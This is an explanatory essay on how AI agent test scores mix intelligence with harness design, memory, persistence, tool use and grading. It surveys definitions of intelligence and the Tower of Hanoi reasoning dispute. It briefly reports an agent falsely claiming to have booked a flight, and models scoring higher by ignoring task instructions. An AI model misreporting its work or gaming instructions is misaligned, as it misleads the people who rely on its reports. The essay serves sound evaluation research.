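# Separating intelligence from persistence, memory and tool use in AI evaluation

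## What a test score is made of

An AI evaluation is a test in which someone gives an AI program an input and scores the output by a fixed rule. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue a given text. Early tests of them mostly consisted of single questions, each marked on a single answer. Many current tests instead involve a whole job, such as repairing a fault in a piece of software or changing a flight booking under an airline's rules. A program that uses tools to work through such a job in many steps is called an agent, and its score is usually the percentage of jobs it completes.

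That percentage partly reflects how intelligent the model is, but it also depends on how long the model keeps working, what it can recall from earlier in the job, how well it uses its tools and how it tends to behave. Some of this depends on software the tester chose.

### Model, harness and system

The model is the trained network itself. It reads and writes text as tokens, short pieces of text that each correspond to a number in its vocabulary. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once, counting both input and output. Information outside the window cannot affect the next output unless the model learned it in training.

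A large language model (LLM) cannot open a file or run a command without a harness. The software blogger Sean Goedecke defines a harness as "the code that wraps the LLM in a loop with tools" in *What have we learned about building agentic AI tools?* The harness writes the prompts, carries out the tool calls, manages the history and controls when the run stops. Many authors call it a "scaffold". An agent test always scores the system, which is the model and harness together.

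### One test from start to finish

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example task in which an agent has to fix a website login that lets people in when they leave the password field empty.

The wording of a task can favour one personality over another, where personality means only a stable tendency in behaviour, such as readiness to take instructions literally. Anthropic recounts that METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, found several tasks in its own collection that told agents to reach a stated score, while the grading program required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instruction lost marks, and models that ignored it did better.

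The harness then assembles the prompt. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the prompt includes the user's request, instructions specific to the model, a list of tools with the format for calling each one, and rules on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission (Bolin, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, 2026). Tool fluency matters here because a model that practised on similar commands in training may have an advantage over one that has not seen them before, even if both would reason equally well about the login.

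Now the model has to work out why an empty password gets through, the part of the job most people would call intelligence. How much it reasons before acting depends on a setting called reasoning effort, which testers do not always control. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, a page on a set of command-line tasks, warns that some agent tools set a fixed effort level or adjust it themselves, in ways an evaluator cannot correct or fully see.

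To read the login code, the model writes a request. The harness carries it out, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again with the longer text. This loop repeats as the model reads, edits and runs tests, perhaps hundreds of times, and an early mistake can spoil later steps. A model's habits also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a statistical task from Terminal-Bench on which some models begin by installing a large set of standard software libraries, while others write the mathematics from scratch. The installation works on a machine with enough RAM, but on one with too little it crashes the run before the model has written any of its solution.

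The history keeps growing because each call to the model includes everything that went before. Eventually it reaches the limit of the context window, and the harness determines what happens next. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a testing framework called Inspect. Its standard agent, described in UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, ends the run by default when the window is full, but a tester can switch on compaction instead. UK AISI's *Compaction* lists several ways of doing this. A model can summarise the history, or the harness can delete old reasoning and all but the last few tool results, or it can drop the oldest messages. By default, compaction starts once the input fills 90% of the window, and the harness can warn the model to save notes to a file beforehand. What an agent remembers therefore depends partly on the model and partly on these settings. For example, if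 the model read early on that the site has a second login route and the summary omits this, the model can't recover that information by reasoning well afterwards.

The harness determines when a run ends, and it can make up for a model's lack of persistence. Codex ends a run when the model writes a message to the user without calling another tool. That message may announce a finished repair or ask a question, so a model that tends to check with the user can fail an automated test just because nobody is there to answer. Inspect's agent requires the model to call a special "submit" tool, and if the model stops calling tools, the harness prompts it to continue or submit. It can also allow several attempts after wrong answers and repeat a request that a content filter blocked.

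When a test limits how many tokens an agent can use, a higher reasoning effort can make each step better but leave the agent with fewer steps. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* points out that output tokens include the tokens a model uses for reasoning. In the hacking exercises that *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examines, the agent could submit as many answers as it liked, and a run ended when it submitted the right answer, overran the context window or used 2.5 million tokens, whichever came first.

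The last step is grading. For the login task, a program tries to log in with an empty password and with the password missing, and checks that the site rejects both attempts. Anthropic's example also checks that the security log records the blocked attempt, and uses a second model to grade the quality of the code. Good graders check the state of the environment after the run instead of relying on the agent's account, because an agent may say it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

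Grading errors also affect scores. Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. The test's grading had several faults, such as rejecting "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and moved the same model to a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Anthropic reports the combined effect of the fixes and the new harness, so the two scores don't show how much each contributed.

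Even when the setup stays the same, a system can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, using three models and two harnesses. A score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The score also depends on how a tester combines repeated runs. If an agent succeeds on three tries in four and the tries are independent, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries, but only about a 42% chance of succeeding in all three.

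### Lacking an ability and failing to show it

If the agent leaves the login unrepaired, it may have been unable to find the fault, or it may have found it and then run out of tokens or stopped to ask a question. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, which is what shows on a particular occasion. The terms go back to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965. Performance can understate competence, as when an anxious student fails an exam in a subject she knows, or overstate it, as when a student who doesn't know the subject passes by cheating.

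It is awkward to talk about what a machine "knows", as we do with students, so *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance and competence without that word. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. The paper argues that researchers are quick to doubt a model's good results and much slower to doubt its bad ones, and it describes three ways a bad result can mislead.

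A test score can depend partly on a skill that the test demands by accident. Hu and Frank tested whether language models track English grammar. They asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and also measured which one the model assigned a higher probability. Models often did better on the probability measure, because answering a question about grammar takes a skill beyond following it.

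Too little computation can also hide an ability, just as a student may fail a sum in her head but solve it on paper. Millière and Rathkopf cite work in which allowing more "thinking" tokens raised scores on hard mathematics and science questions. If a model fails a problem at low reasoning effort but solves it at high effort, the failure was poor evidence of inability. Finally, interference inside the network can hide an ability. A small model that has learned a general method for a kind of addition can keep giving wrong answers while memorised answers interfere with that method.

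It is hard to decide which demands of a test are incidental to the ability it measures. Webb and colleagues reported that language models match or beat the average person at analogy puzzles made of letter strings. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw performance fall, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool for running code. Both sides can accept every score and still disagree about whether counting is part of the ability or separate from it. The same disagreement can arise over persistence or memory in an agent test.

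"Ideal conditions" also need to be chosen carefully. More time and a better memory seem fair, but a harness that reports each wrong answer and allows unlimited attempts will eventually reward guessing, which few people would call competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that a single success or failure is not enough to show whether a system has a capacity.

### The claim at issue

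According to Goedecke, models from OpenAI and Anthropic suddenly became "agentic" in late 2025, meaning they could reliably complete complex tasks from beginning to end. He discussed the change in 2026 in reply to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had asked why progress has not slowed down more if harder tasks take longer to run and so require more computation to train on.

In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Goedecke argues as part of his answer that intelligence is only one of the traits behind what a model can do. The jump in capability might have come from greater intelligence, but it might also have come from a larger working memory, rote familiarity with the basic tools of a harness, better attention to what is in the context window, or "simply a personality more suited to tools like Claude Code or Codex". A developer could instil such traits through clever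 tricks, or even by rewording the standing instructions, without much more computation. In a footnote, he adds his own favourite explanation, which is that training on longer and longer tasks may have made models more persistent.

Goedecke offers all this as a possibility. He doesn't measure any of the traits or give an experiment that varies one while holding another fixed, and the only case he works through is a dispute about models and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. He also concedes that every trait on his list is "plausibly" intelligence, which leaves open whether he is separating intelligence from related traits or listing its parts. The list could also include harnesses, which are outside the model. In his earlier post on agentic tools, he credits the progress of 2025 to better harnesses as well as better models.

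The field's vocabulary makes the question harder to see. Zhu and Cai (2026) observe in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that people use "more agentic" to describe at least four changes that can happen independently: a stronger model, a richer harness, a longer task, and access to an environment where actions have greater consequences.

### Why it matters which trait moved

A difference between two models' scores can come from the test set-up as well as from the models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the harness alone changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, both models from 2025. On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic kept the model, harness and tasks the same, varied only the computing resources, and found a gap of 6 percentage points between the tightest and the most generous setting. It advises scepticism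 about leads of under 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups. One score will rarely show both how models compare and how far the best systems can go. Epoch AI recommends one standard harness for the first purpose and the leading commercial products for the second.

Forecasters extrapolate from past gains, but how a gain continues may depend on which trait produced it. If the gain of late 2025 came mostly from practice with tools, it could level off once models have mastered them, whereas a gain in general problem-solving might carry over to work that nobody trained the models for. Changes in the tests can also look like progress. After Epoch AI upgraded its harness in February 2026, it retested key models and recorded significantly better scores, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

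When tests are used to judge risk, a low score can be falsely reassuring. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tracking and forecasting autonomous software skills as an important part of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. If a model fails a dangerous task because it cannot reason well enough, a better harness may not help it much. If it fails because it stops early or loses its notes, someone else may be able to fix that with some programming. A system's authority is a separate matter from its abilities, because a weak model can receive broad credentials, as Zhu and Cai remark.

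A manager deciding what work to hand over to AI has less reason to care which trait produced a success than whether it will recur in her own office, with her own tools and standards. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR paid four active maintainers of three of the software projects behind SWE-bench Verified to review proposed repairs from five AI models alongside the original human ones. The maintainers would not have accepted many of the repairs that passed the automated tests.

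## Whether intelligence can be told apart from the traits around it

Whether a better memory or greater persistence makes a model more intelligent depends partly on what "intelligence" means. People often use the word to mean the ability to solve unfamiliar problems from the information at hand. Researchers have defined it more precisely, and three of their definitions matter most for testing AI because each leads to a different kind of test.

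### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can also produce skill by building knowledge into a program or training it on so many examples that it seldom encounters anything new. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests Chollet devised, describes this as "buying" skill. A chess program that has played millions of games may beat someone who learned the rules last month, although the beginner has probably learned far more from each game.

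Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. His definition accounts for the range of tasks, the system's priors (what it has before learning starts), its experience, and generalisation difficulty (how far the test tasks differ from that experience). Roughly, his formula divides the generalisation difficulty of the tasks a system masters by the priors and experience it needed, and averages the result over the range of tasks. Two systems with the same skill can therefore differ greatly in intelligence.

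Chollet's formal measure of intelligence depends on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, which no general method can compute. His practical test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on basic ideas that people learn very early in life, such as objects and counting. But an ARC score is the percentage of puzzles solved, so it is a proxy for learning efficiency only if developers have not trained heavily on similar puzzles.

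*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the everyday notion reduces to it. For example, defining intelligence as efficient learning gives no credit for what someone already knows, though many people would count some of that knowledge as part of intelligence.

### The general factor

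People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests are as different as vocabulary and mentally rotating shapes. Factor analysis is a statistical method for describing many correlated scores with a few underlying dimensions. On human tests, it usually produces one dimension that accounts for much of the overlap. Charles Spearman described this dimension in 1904, and psychologists call it the general factor, or *g*.

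Researchers look for a general factor, *g*, by giving a varied set of tests to many people. The factor describes differences among those people, so it can't be calculated from one person's scores alone. The same holds for AI models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used scores from 156 models to look for a general factor.

Finding a general factor in test scores doesn't show what causes it. Godfrey Thomson, who disputed Spearman's interpretation, showed that scores will correlate even without a single general ability if each test draws on many small abilities and the tests overlap in the ones they use. Effort will also contribute to the general factor, along with reasoning, if people who try harder do better on every test.

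### A profile of separate abilities

Raymond Cattell divided general intelligence into fluid ability, which is skill at working out new problems, and crystallised ability, which is the use of knowledge and methods already learned. John Horn added more abilities, and John Carroll published a large survey of factor-analytic studies in 1993. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which most major IQ tests now follow, combines their work in three levels, with the general factor at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

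Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, used the theory to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapted human tests to ten domains, each worth 10 points out of 100.

| Domain | What the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
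| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning, inferring what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information for a short time | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
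| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Understanding and producing speech and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These totals are out of date, and in August 2026 the project page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still showed only those two models. The battery consists of task descriptions with examples, which people can grade by hand, and they accept that different graders may reach different totals. They also acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. More fundamentally, CHC theory may not suit machines at all. It came from studying how people differ from one another, and a language model's abilities may not group in the same way.

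Memory makes up three of the ten domains in the framework by Hendrycks and colleagues, so it carries 30% of the total score, while persistence has no domain of its own. The framework gives little credit for outside help. They call it a "capability contortion" when a strength covers for a weakness, such as using a huge context window in place of long-term memory, or a search tool in place of reliable recall. It is hard to say what counts as such a workaround. For example, GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that lets it reason in writing before it answers, which also uses fluency with text to get past a limit on what the network can do in one step.

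Even a narrow entry in the profile can depend on how the test is set up. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the player sorts cards by colour, shape or number and infers the current rule from being told "right" or "wrong". The rule changes without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues use this test for the one point they allot to adaptation, and they gave GPT-5 zero. Haznitrama and colleagues gave GPT-5 their own easy version and recorded scores of 0.848 in text and 0.824 with images. They calculate that a careful person with the worst luck would score 0.714. The two groups may have used different rules, reasoning settings or pass marks, but either result alone would make the matter look more settled than it is.

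### What an average hides

A total score of 57 could describe a system that is mediocre at everything, or one that is excellent at some things and very poor at others. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point. They say a system that scored 90% overall but zero for long-term storage would have "a form of 'amnesia'", and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead changes how the domain scores combine. An ordinary average lets a strength make up fully for a weakness. The generalised mean has a setting, *p*, that controls how far this can happen. For domain scores s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 1, it is:

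M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lowest scores. A system that scores 1.0 in one domain and 0.2 in another gets 0.60, 0.45 and 0.33 on the three measures. Fourati averages M(p) over *p* from −1 to 1 and calls the result a coherence-based score. GPT-4 gets 7% on it and GPT-5 gets 24%.

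The drop for GPT-5 comes largely from its zero for long-term storage. Its ordinary average is 58% in Fourati's version (a point above the original total), its geometric mean is 16%, and its harmonic mean rounds to zero. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero, so the calculation replaces zeros with one in a million. This arbitrary floor partly determines how low the new score is, although Fourati considers it too small to affect the scores. With ten domains and one zero, a floor of one in a thousand would roughly double GPT-5's geometric mean, to about 32%.

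Fourati also imagines a successor to GPT-5 whose only improvement is a rise in storage from 0 to 30%. The ordinary average would gain 3 points, while the geometric mean would jump above 50%. This sensitivity may fairly reflect the removal of a bottleneck, but it also means that a small error in measuring the weakest domain could outweigh everything else. For outside support, Fourati notes that 24% is nearer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of ARC puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. The comparison for GPT-4 uses a different reasoning test. Two models are too few to show much, and percentages from unrelated scales can easily be close by chance.

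How far one ability can make up for another also depends on the work. A model that retains nothing from one day to the next could be excellent at proving a theorem in one sitting but very frustrating to work with on a six-month project. No single way of averaging the scores suits both jobs, which is a good reason to keep the profile.

### Stored knowledge and fluid ability

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks current models have a great deal of crystallised ability and much less fluid ability. In his view, they make up for being less "smart" with very broad knowledge and strong rules of thumb, most of which apply only in a particular field.

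In people, fluid ability and knowledge are closely linked. People have limited time to study and limited capacity to memorise, so someone who knows a great deal has probably learned quickly. Models can train for far longer and seem able to memorise far more, so extensive knowledge is weaker evidence of fluid ability in a model than in a person. Greenblatt concludes that simple comparisons with people often overestimate AI. He also thinks models are relatively better at adapting quickly within a task than at learning over a longer period. Even so, he expects AI to take over AI research fully within about six years.

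In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-4 scored 8 out of 10 for knowledge and 0 for on-the-spot reasoning, which fits his view very well. GPT-5 scored 9 and 7, which fits less well, although its 0 for storing new information matches his doubts about longer-term learning.

A rival explanation for models' weakness on long tasks is lack of practice, since developers train them on huge numbers of short exercises and few that last for days. Greenblatt replies that people can take on longer projects after very few examples, and that learning too slowly from the task itself is part of what he calls low fluid ability. The two sides agree on much of the evidence but differ over whether to call the cause a gap in training or a gap in ability. Chollet's definition supports calling it a gap in ability, because needing more practice counts against a system's intelligence under that definition.

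### The separation argument

Goedecke's claim that intelligence is only one of the traits behind a model's performance can be put as a short argument:

1. A system's score depends on several traits, including reasoning, memory, persistence, tool fluency and personality.
2. Some of these can change while the ability to work out unfamiliar problems stays the same.
3. So a difference between two scores does not, on its own, show a difference in intelligence.

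Two systems with different scores may well differ in intelligence, but the scores don't establish this if the other traits haven't been ruled out as explanations for the difference. The argument doesn't require the traits to be independent or to add up to a total.

Premise 2 is best supported when the model stays fixed. When Epoch AI changed only the harness, GPT-5's score changed although the trained network was the same. Anyone who thinks intelligence belongs to the network has to accept that the score can change while intelligence does not. The premise is less secure for traits that come from training. If a developer trains a model on longer tasks and its score rises, the model may have become more persistent, better at reasoning, or both. Goedecke's favourite explanation for the progress of late 2025 involves a trait of this kind, so the argument doesn't rule it out or confirm it.

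An experiment by Haznitrama and colleagues takes the opposite approach, raising the demand on memory while trying to keep the reasoning the same. A model searches for a token hidden in one of several boxes, and each time it finds the token, a new one appears in a box that has not held one before. The sensible method is to keep track of which boxes are still possible. In the easy text version, with eight boxes, nine of the ten models scored 1.000 and the tenth scored 0.951. In the hard version, with twelve boxes and two kinds of token at once, only two models still scored 1.000, and the lowest score fell to 0.536.

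A tester who used only the easy version would have rated nine of these models equal. The hard version separates them, though the principle of the search is the same. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because following two kinds of token may also make the reasoning harder. The models also had their full move history available, so their difficulty was in keeping track of information they still had, which is closer to reasoning than plain forgetting is.

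### Memory and persistence as parts of intelligence

If memory is part of intelligence, premise 2 looks confused, because a change in memory is then a change in intelligence. A person who forgets each step of a ten-step argument on reaching the next, for example, can't follow it. Psychology also supports this objection. CHC theory counts memory among the broad abilities, and Fourati cites research in which limits on working memory and mental speed constrained people's reasoning and learning.

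Suppose a woman with amnesia can't retain anything new for more than an hour. She solves logic puzzles as well as she ever did, but if she tries to learn a new job, she has to start again every morning. Her intelligence is intact in the working sense of the word. Under Chollet's definition, she has lost a good deal of it, because she can still pick up a rule within a sitting but acquires almost no lasting skill. A profile would show a very low score for long-term storage and good scores elsewhere. All three descriptions are consistent about what she can do, and the profile is the most useful.

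The best reply to the objection is that parts of a thing can vary separately. Even if memory is part of intelligence, a higher score may come from memory, reasoning or both, and people will still want to know which. The argument still holds if its conclusion is about reasoning instead of intelligence. The objection does succeed against the flat claim that a new model "isn't smarter, it just remembers more", since that claim depends on how intelligence is defined. The reply also works better for some kinds of memory than for others. Storage from one day to the next can be separated from reasoning fairly easily, but reasoning fails if short-term memory for the steps of an argument gets much worse.

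Persistence is easier to separate from intelligence. A gifted student might answer exam questions faster than anyone in her class, then get bored and leave after twenty minutes. Her mark would be poor, and the mark alone couldn't distinguish her from a weaker student who stayed to the end. Her teacher would still think she is gifted, because the answers she wrote are excellent. Chollet's definition of intelligence wouldn't count leaving early against her, because it measures what she learns relative to her experience.

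There is still a case for counting persistence as part of intelligence. Some problems can only be solved by a long search, and a student who can never stay with a proof for a week will be unable to do some mathematics, however quick she is. She will also learn less over the years. Whether that makes her less intelligent or only less accomplished is partly a matter of definition, but a tester can learn a lot from the quality of her work before she stopped.

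A mathematician working without paper can lose track of a long calculation that she could easily finish with it. Few people would say that taking away the paper made her less intelligent. The line between intelligence and outside help is harder to draw for a language model, because the text it writes while reasoning serves as its scratch paper, and most people regard that text as part of its thinking. A notes file that the harness provides seems more like the mathematician's paper, yet both the file and the reasoning text consist of words that the model wrote and can read again.

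Written notes help models with only some kinds of difficulty. When Haznitrama and colleagues gave models simple aids that people use, such as notes and hints about patterns, the models improved fairly consistently at card sorting but gained little on a box-search task and on abstract pattern puzzles. Evaluators therefore can't attribute a model's failure to a lack of notes without also testing it with notes.

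### Whether only performance matters

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose that AI evaluation stop trying to measure intelligence. They identify three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI: generality, the aim of performing well across many tasks; stability, the belief that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence; and realism, the belief that a real inner property explains success. They argue that evaluation needs only generality. Their basic definition of a model's generality is its expected score over whatever mix of tasks it faces, and the formula includes no hidden trait.

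Their evidence includes a comparison between ARC and LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Models that score higher on ARC don't always do better on LMArena. This counts against treating ARC as a measure of general usefulness, but it doesn't show that ARC fails to measure reasoning. Votes may also depend on tone, length and how agreeable an answer sounds, so some mismatch is to be expected if intelligence can be separated from other traits.

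Dhar and colleagues plot success against difficulty because two models can have the same mean score while one fails on easy tasks and the other only on the hardest. They measure how tightly success clusters and treat a smaller spread as greater generality. A system that solves only the very easiest tasks would score well on this measure alone, so the spread needs to be reported with a measure of how much the system gets right.

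For many buyers they are right, as long as the system, the harness and the kind of work stay the same. When one of these changes, the causes matter, and an average over past tasks doesn't show whether a failure came from poor reasoning or from something a better harness could fix. People can want this distinction without believing in a single inner property called intelligence, because failures have different causes and respond to different remedies. Dhar and colleagues could accept that while rejecting realism.

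### No test without memory or effort

Every test requires some memory and effort, so perhaps nothing would be left to measure without them. Raven's Progressive Matrices are a good candidate for a counterexample, because psychologists use them to measure abstract reasoning with little reliance on knowledge. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of patterns with one missing, which the solver has to supply.

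Haznitrama and colleagues gave models a text version of the puzzles, and traits other than intelligence still affected the scores. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4 Fast reasoned for so long that they ran out of output space and did worse. The researchers therefore switched it off for those two, and Grok 4 Fast then got the highest multiple-choice score, 69%. The answer format also affected the scores. Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5 by 58.5% to 54% when choosing from eight options, but lost by 46% to 60.5% when the models had to write the missing item, although with 200 puzzles the smaller gap could be chance. GLM 4.5V scored 3.5% on the multiple-choice version, where blind guessing would give 12.5%, so something besides weak reasoning must have lowered its score.

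Evaluators can compare two models' reasoning fairly even though, as the objection rightly says, subtracting everything else leaves no pure reasoning score. Steel has a strength only at a given temperature, so engineers compare two steels by testing both at the same temperature, then at others. Evaluators can likewise give two models the same token allowance, notes and answer format, then repeat the test with other settings. If one model leads at every setting, those conditions probably don't explain its lead. If different models lead at different settings, there is no single ranking, and evaluators have to name the conditions when they say which model reasons better.

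Equal conditions still don't guarantee equal traits. An engineer can set temperature directly, but an evaluator can only set a model's allowance and observe how much of it the model uses. Two models given 2 million tokens each have the same opportunity to persist, even if one gives up after 50,000.

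## Persistence: stopping early, making slips and running out of budget

A model that stops after 50,000 of its 2 million tokens may fail a task it could have finished. A second model may work to the end but get one step wrong, and a third may still be working correctly when its tokens run out. A test that scores only the finished task gives all three zero. Only the first model has a problem with persistence, and telling the other two to continue would not help them.

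### Why a score can't tell quitting from slipping

Suppose a task has *n* steps. Before each step there is a chance *q* that the model stops, and if it goes on, it gets the step right with probability *p*. It therefore gets through any one step with probability p(1 − q). If the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the result, its chance of finishing the task correctly is:

P(success) = (p(1 − q))^n

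The Tower of Hanoi is a convenient example. The puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on the first peg. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work, and ten disks take 1,023 moves.

A model that never quits and gets 99.9% of its moves right solves the ten-disk puzzle with probability 0.999^1,023, or about 36%. A model that never makes a wrong move but has a 0.1% chance of quitting before each one also succeeds about 36% of the time, as does a model with half of each weakness. Repeating the test measures the success rate more precisely but doesn't show whether wrong moves or quitting caused the failures. Testing other sizes of tower doesn't help, because the formula gives all three models the same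 score at every size.

A tester can tell the two models apart from their lists of moves. Each model fails about 64 of 100 runs, but the slipping model's failed lists contain a wrong move, while the quitting model's are correct up to the point where it stops. If the tester counts each run only up to its first slip or stop, each model makes about 64,000 moves in total. Dividing the 64 first slips, or the 64 stops, by 64,000 recovers the rate of 0.1%.

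A budget cuts a run off at a fixed point, no matter how accurate the model is or whether it would have continued. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) allows 12 tokens for writing down each Hanoi move. On that estimate, ten disks need about 12,300 tokens and 13 disks about 98,000, so a model with a limit of 64,000 can't list all the moves for 13 disks. The benchmark leaves out any problem whose shortest solution would not fit. For models that can write 32,000 tokens, it stops at eight disks, which take about 3,060 tokens plus whatever the model uses for reasoning.

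These causes can overlap. A model may stop early because it expects to run out of budget. It may also work out its moves less carefully to stay within the budget, and a lack of effort then looks like a slip in the transcript.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, set off a long argument over which of these causes explained models' failures. It tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. It mainly compared models that reason at length before answering with versions that don't, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, and it also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model gave 25 answers at each size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer, and a simulator checked every move.

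On small puzzles, the plain versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, and both solved almost none of the large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight disks. These models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but near the size at which they began to fail, they wrote less, even though most of their token budget was unused. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of a fundamental limit in how these models reason.

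The researchers also put the full method for solving the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size, which surprised them because following a method should take much less work than discovering one.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the test's design. In output posted by someone who repeated the Hanoi experiment, a model described the pattern and then said it would stop "to avoid making this too long". An automatic marker counts this as a failure, though the model may well have had the right method. Lawsen accepted that most models failed at sizes well within their token limits, and suggested that they stopped early because they misjudged those limits.

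Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, a puzzle of 32,767 moves. Lawsen reports "very high accuracy", with fewer than 5,000 tokens per answer. The result is preliminary. Lawsen gives no percentage or number of trials, and explains in a footnote that there was no money for a sample large enough to be statistically strong. Lawsen credits Claude Opus, an AI model, with most of the writing, and corrected an error in an earlier version's token calculations.

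Even a perfect result would leave much of the dispute open, because the program is a textbook exercise that a model could reproduce from memory. That is one reason Shojaee and colleagues did not allow code. They compare their test to a maths exam in which the teacher already has the answers and wants to see whether the student can integrate by hand. The program does suggest that the models already had the method. So does the Apple test with the method in the prompt, since supplying it made no difference. Evidence from both sides therefore suggests that the models had trouble carrying the method out.

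Lawsen's criticism of another puzzle, River Crossing, was stronger. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original experiment marked models as failing at those sizes. Shojaee and colleagues later removed those sizes but replied that their main finding still held, because most models were already failing at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

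### Shorter steps and a larger allowance

If models fail because the answer is too long, asking for it in instalments should help. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that was not in the Apple experiment. They gave the model the current position, asked for a fixed number of moves, and started the next request from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials at each tower size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks.

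This is good evidence that length isn't the whole explanation, but it doesn't prove that the model couldn't reason. Errors still compound across instalments, so a model that gets each instalment right 95% of the time and needs 25 of them will get the whole solution right only about 28% of the time. Working in instalments may also add a difficulty, because the model has to work out from an arbitrary position which part of the solution it has reached.

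The same researchers found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could write very long answers to a different puzzle, River Crossing, which they tested only at sizes that have a solution. The model reliably solved it for 100 pairs with a four-seat boat. One pair can ferry all the others across, so this takes 197 crossings, not far short of the 255 moves for eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. But the crossings repeat one simple pattern, whereas Hanoi requires keeping track of a changing arrangement of disks. The model had most trouble with five pairs and three seats, where the solution is much shorter but very few sequences of crossings work. A lack of persistence would be an odd explanation for doing worse on the shorter problem.

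*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to eight disks, allowing 30,000 tokens for each answer. The models' performance collapsed even though no answer reached the limit, so the token limit wasn't the main problem at these sizes. The study ran each condition only once, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain.

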